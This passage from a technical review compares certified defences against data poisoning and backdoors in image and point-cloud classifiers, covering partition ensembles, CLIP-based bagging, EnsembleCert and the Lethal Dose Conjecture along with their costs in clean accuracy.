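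The evaluations have other gaps. More than 73% of the defences are tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet. The review dates all five of the most common attacks to 2021 or earlier. About 65% of the AI papers and 80% of the security papers report attack success rates, but only 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. About 5% of the papers report running time.

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using more than 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which a defender applies before training, kept attack success at 1% or less with useful clean accuracy (roughly 66% to 80%). The other defences failed to stop the attacks, ruined clean accuracy or did not finish running. The researchers kept each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are.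 None of the 16 is a splitting defence discussed above, so the results don't show how well splitting works, but they are a reason for caution about relying on tests with small images.

When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. CloudFort's low figures each come from a single run, so some of them could partly reflect luck.

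Abad and colleagues also applied the defences to models without a backdoor, and many of the defences lowered clean accuracy there too. Most of the papers they reviewed don't discuss this.

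## Why splitting lowers clean accuracy, and what reduces the loss

Most splitting defences give each voting model less information than an ordinary classifier has. Each sub-model in Deep Partition Aggregation trains on a fraction of the samples, each one in feature partition aggregation receives a few pixels of each image, and PointGuard's classifier receives 16 points at a time. These models make more mistakes on clean inputs than a classifier with all the data, and voting corrects only some of them. CloudFort uses much larger partial clouds, and it loses accuracy through false alarms.

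### Which mistakes a vote can correct

In a large ensemble where every sub-model labels 60 of 100 test images correctly, the accuracy of the vote depends on how much the sub-models' mistakes overlap. If a different, random 60% of the sub-models labels each image correctly, the vote is right on all 100. If all the sub-models make the same mistakes on the same 40 images, the vote is right on only 60, the same as a single sub-model.

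Real ensembles fall between these extremes. An unusual picture of a frog is hard for any sub-model trained on few frogs, so many sub-models may classify it as a deer. Levine and Feizi make the sub-models' mistakes less alike by giving each sub-model its own fixed random seed, which they found best for accuracy. PointGuard's votes also share some mistakes, so even with 1,000 votes per object, it mislabelled about one object in ten.

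### A fair measure of the loss

To measure how much a defence lowers clean accuracy, researchers should train the same architecture on the same data with and without the defence, then compare the two models on the same test inputs. The CloudFort estimates above do not meet this standard because they compare models from different training runs.

Testing both classifiers on the same inputs also shows which predictions changed. Suppose the undefended classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean objects correctly and the defended one labels 870 correctly. This drop of three percentage points could mean that the defence made 30 correct predictions wrong and corrected none, or that it made 80 wrong and corrected 50.

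Some defences change the architecture as well as the data. The researcher then needs a third model, with the new architecture but without the split, to separate the two effects.

### One network against several on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi measured how much clean accuracy Deep Partition Aggregation loses on their reduced ImageNet images. Their undefended model is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with layers twice the standard width. The next table compares it with single sub-models and whole ensembles. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary clean accuracy. Top-100 accuracy allows 100 guesses per image from 1,000 classes, so each sub-model votes for its 100 most likely classes.

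| Parts (k) | One sub-model, top-1 | Ensemble, top-1 | One sub-model, top-100 | Ensemble, top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 52.53% | – | 97.03% | – |
| 3 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 90.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 85.71% | 91.95% |
| 7 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 81.20% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 77.33% | 86.85% |
| 16 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 72.27% | 83.17% |

Splitting the data into three parts lowers top-1 accuracy by 16.6 points, yet even a unanimous vote of the three sub-models can certify a prediction against only one inserted or removed image. Splitting it into 16 parts lowers accuracy by 34.2 points.

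Voting adds 3.04 points of top-1 accuracy when the training data is split into three parts and 7.36 when it is split into 16. A single sub-model trained on a sixteenth of the data is 41.6 points less accurate than the undefended network, so voting recovers less than a fifth of the loss. On the easier top-100 measure, voting recovers 44% of it.

Wang and Feizi treat the number of guesses allowed as a measure of difficulty. A sub-model that has seen few images of each class may still narrow the answer to 100 candidates, even if it can't pick the right one. Wang and Feizi take the small losses in top-100 accuracy as a sign that splitting could suit tasks with coarse categories. That is plausible, but top-100 accuracy is only a stand-in for such a task, and some tasks, such as recognising traffic signs for a car, need a single answer.

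The figures for three parts look slightly odd. Going from three parts to four lowers a sub-model's top-1 accuracy by 8.9 points, but going from four to seven lowers it by only 5.5, even though it cuts the data much more. The tables don't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so the gain of 3.04 points could be partly due to one set of sub-models that happened to perform well.

The sub-models are also narrower than the undefended network, which could account for some of the loss. With four parts, each sub-model has the standard ResNet-50 width. Wang and Feizi trained one network of that width on the full dataset, and it reached 50.72% accuracy. Narrowing therefore explains about 1.8 points of the 20.5-point loss, and splitting the data explains the other 18.7.

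### How many parts a dataset can support

Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of parts with the data-to-complexity ratio:

k ≈ N / n

Here N is the training set size, and n is the number of samples one model needs to come close to the defender's target accuracy. Under this rule, one sub-model's accuracy serves as a slightly pessimistic estimate of the ensemble's.

Suppose a defender wants 90% top-100 accuracy on ImageNet. A sub-model trained on a third of the images reaches 90.92%, and one trained on a quarter reaches 85.71%, so the rule gives three parts. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the ensemble of four also passes 90%. If the defender wants 50% top-1 accuracy, even a third of the images is far too few, and under the rule the defender should not split the data.

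The defender can estimate n with little compute by training single models on small fractions of the data. One of the 16 ImageNet sub-models took 0.2 hours to train, while the full ensemble took 2.9 hours.

The number of samples a model needs varies greatly by task. This table combines Levine and Feizi's results on small images with Wang and Feizi's on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Parts | Training images per class in each part | Clean accuracy |
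|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 5 | 95.9% |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 18 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100 | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 16 | 80 | 18.3% |

Five examples of each handwritten digit are enough for an accurate vote, whereas 80 examples of each ImageNet class are far too few.

Dividing ModelNet40's 9,843 training clouds into ten parts would leave each sub-model with about 25 clouds per class on average, and fewer for the smaller classes. Even if all ten sub-models agreed, their vote could certify a prediction against only five insertions or removals. Certifying a prediction against 15 poisoned clouds would require 30 parts, each with only about eight clouds per class.

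Whether 25 clouds per class are enough depends on how hard the shapes are to tell apart, so it can't be determined from the table. Sub-models could probably still separate airplanes from lamps, but they might confuse chairs with stools. A defender could find out by training one PointNet on a tenth of the dataset.

### Starting from a pre-trained encoder

A sub-model needs fewer samples if it doesn't have to learn from scratch what edges, textures and objects look like. It can instead build on a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, Liu, Qu and colleagues used CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They trained only a final layer on top of it.

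They combined this with bagging, training each of 1,000 classifiers on a small random sample of the training set. For comparison, they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. STL10 has ten classes of photographs and only 5,000 training images. The last column gives the average number of changed training samples the certificate covers, counting only correctly classified test images with a small white square as the trigger.

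| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, bagging | Average certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, ResNet-18 | 75.5% | 55.9% | 5.0 |
| STL10, CLIP | 98.5% | 97.9% | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 56.6% | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 95.4% | 90.7% | 357.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 51.6% | 7.2% | 0.06 |
| TinyImageNet, CLIP | 75.1% | 62.9% | 19.4 |

With CLIP, the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 39 points to 5, and the average certificate becomes almost 18 times as large. On TinyImageNet, the loss falls from 44 points to 12. On STL10, bagging with CLIP is 0.6 points less accurate than undefended CLIP, which is the fair comparison, although it is 22 points more accurate than an undefended ResNet-18.

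Liu, Qu and colleagues chose the size of the random samples to maximise the certificate. In their STL10 tests, larger samples gave higher accuracy, so a defender who accepts a smaller certificate might lose less accuracy than the table shows.

Keeping the encoder fixed also makes a large ensemble practical. On STL10, retraining the encoder for each classifier raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, but training took 13 times as long and the models took up 338 gigabytes instead of about 22 megabytes.

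Another method classifies a test image by a vote among the training images with the closest CLIP features. On CIFAR-10, its average certificate was 962 changed samples, larger than bagging's, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 86.5%.

But all 1,000 classifiers depend on the same encoder, so a backdoor in it could affect every vote. The certificates don't count changes to the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used to train it. Liu, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can poison encoders, but don't study the problem. The defence therefore helps a defender who has good reason to trust the encoder more than the labelled training data. CLIP works on images, so a defender of point clouds would need a different encoder.

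### Getting more out of each sample

Better data augmentation can also reduce the number of samples a model needs, without any outside data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, trained the sub-models of Deep Partition Aggregation with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of random changes to training images. On CIFAR-10, the new sub-models trained with half as much data were about as accurate as the original ones. On GTSRB, they needed only a quarter to a third as much data.

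The researchers used this gain to divide the data into more parts while keeping each sub-model about as accurate as before. At similar levels of certified accuracy, the ensemble could tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. A defender could instead keep the same number of parts and get higher clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues credit the augmentation alone, but they also trained their CIFAR-10 sub-models for 600 epochs instead of 200, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. Running the old augmentation with the new training settings would show how much each change contributed. CutMix, the patch-mixing method described earlier, might also help.

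### Fewer parts with larger certificates

If the certificate for each part were less pessimistic, a defender could use fewer parts and so give each sub-model more data. The usual certificate assumes a sub-model is compromised as soon as one of its training samples changes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation. Its method, EnsembleCert, covers only attackers who change training labels, not images.

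For each sub-model and each class, EnsembleCert first needs the fewest label changes that would make the sub-model vote for that class. It then finds the fewest total label changes that would make a different class win the ensemble's vote.

Suppose seven of ten sub-models vote "frog", two vote "deer" and one votes "cat", and "frog" wins ties. An attacker must change at least three votes to make another label win, so the usual certificate covers two changed labels. If changing any sub-model's vote requires changing at least 40 labels, the attacker must change at least 120, and the certificate covers 119.

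Calculating how many labels each sub-model can withstand is the hard part. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a mathematical result that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training samples. In the simplest version, with two classes, the prediction is the sign of

y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ

where yᵢ is the label of training image i, written as +1 or −1, and Qᵢ measures how similar that image is to the test image. Suppose this sum is 20, and the largest terms are 5, 4 and 3. Changing a label reverses the sign of its term and so lowers the sum by twice the term's value. Changing the first two labels lowers the sum to 2, and changing the third lowers it to −4. The prediction therefore withstands two changed labels but not three, and no other choice of labels would work faster.

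On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified robustness to a median of 219 changed labels with ten parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images. Both results used strong regularisation, a training penalty that limits how much a few labels can influence the model. With weak regularisation, more parts gave larger certificates, as in earlier work.

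The improvement is also measured against ensembles of the same kind. Levine and Feizi's version for changed labels, which used different sub-models, guaranteed predictions against 392 label changes for half of all CIFAR-10 test images, with misclassified images counted in the total. EnsembleCert's 219 therefore doesn't show that using ten parts beats the best earlier defence.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, one such model kept some certified accuracy against 1,000 changed labels (2% of the training set), and its certified accuracy was significantly higher than that of the corresponding ensembles. So splitting the training set may be unnecessary for some models if attackers change only labels.

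These results provide little evidence about ordinary backdoors, which also involve altered images. The models also rely on an encoder trained on the unlabelled images, so poisoned images could affect every sub-model. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested ordinary networks only with a simple linear design and few parts. They describe clean accuracy as competitive but show it in plots, so it is hard to tell how many points higher it would be with fewer parts.

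The EnsembleCert paper suggests extending its method to attackers who slightly alter training images but keep the labels correct. The step that combines the sub-models would still work, but researchers would need an efficient way to calculate how many altered images each sub-model can withstand.

### Narrower sub-models save time

Training 16 full-sized networks takes far more computation than training Wang and Feizi's narrower ones. The computation in most layers grows with the square of their width, so a network whose width is divided by √k needs about 1/k as much computation. Together, the k networks should then need about as much as the original.

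Every ensemble trained faster than the single network. Prediction was slower because every sub-model has to classify every test image. The table shows the time needed to classify the 50,000 test images on one graphics processor, in batches of 128 or 512.

| Model | Batches of 128 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 14.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 sub-models | 28.9 seconds | 26.6 seconds |
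| 9 sub-models | 58.9 seconds | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 sub-models | 119.4 seconds | 77.9 seconds |

Wang and Feizi explain that some parts of the network, such as the final layer with its 1,000 classes, shrink only in proportion to the width. These parts dominate once the network is narrow, so the saving would be larger with fewer classes. Narrowing does not recover clean accuracy, but it makes an ensemble practical for a defender.

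### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang and colleagues argue that part of the trade-off is unavoidable. Their Lethal Dose Conjecture states that if the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean samples to classify an input accurately, no defence trained on N samples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. Wang and Feizi later used this ratio to choose the number of parts.

"About" here means up to a constant factor, which the conjecture does not specify. If a task needs 1,000 clean samples and the defender has 50,000, the limit is some fixed multiple of 50. The attacker in the conjecture knows the clean data distribution and can insert and remove samples.

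The reasoning compares two possible worlds, U and V, in which the test input has different correct labels. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V give to the same event. Wang and colleagues prove two facts:

- A learner needs at least a constant multiple of 1/δ clean samples to tell U from V reliably.
- An attacker can make N samples from U look exactly like N samples from V by changing δN of them on average.

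If the worlds differ by δ = 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 clean samples. An attacker who changes about 50 of 50,000 samples can hide this difference completely, so no defence can work in both worlds.

These two facts don't prove the conjecture for every task, because a real task may be hard for reasons that no single pair of worlds captures. Wang and colleagues prove it in three simplified cases:

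- The classes already form perfectly separate clusters, and the learner only has to match each cluster to its label. With k classes, this takes on the order of k samples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training set defeats any defence.
- The inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each label. With m possible inputs, it needs on the order of m samples, and the attacker needs to poison about 1/m of the training set.
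- Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points around an unknown centre. The closer an input lies to the boundary between two classes, the more clean samples the learner needs and the fewer poisoned ones the attacker needs.

Each proof covers only learners that meet certain conditions, such as treating class names as interchangeable. For photographs, traffic signs and point clouds, the limit remains a conjecture.

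If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its sub-models use the most data-efficient method available. With 50 parts of 1,000 images each, a unanimous vote certifies up to 25 changes, which is the same order of magnitude as N/n = 50. A defence that tolerates several times as much poison wouldn't contradict the conjecture, and that difference can matter a great deal in practice.

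Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample, in which a vote among nearest neighbours had tolerated far more poisoned CIFAR-10 images than Deep Partition Aggregation when the required accuracy was low. Deep Partition Aggregation became about as robust when they used a similar nearest-neighbour method for its sub-models. The advantage therefore seems to come from the nearest-neighbour method needing less data, not from a better way of combining votes.

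The conjecture applies separately to each test input, and some inputs need more data than others. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9. As a defender splits the training data into more parts, the sub-models should start to fail on the hard inputs while the easy ones still have large certificates. Accuracy on particular classes can therefore fall by much more than the few points lost on average.

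Treating each input separately can also overstate the danger. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because one poisoned training set may not be able to change many different predictions at once. This objection applies less to backdoors, since a single trigger can link many inputs to the same false label.

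The conjecture concerns only poisoned training data, so it does not limit the accuracy of CloudFort, PointGuard or PointCert, which split the test input. For defences that split the training set, it implies that tolerating more poison without losing accuracy requires more training data or a method that learns from fewer samples.
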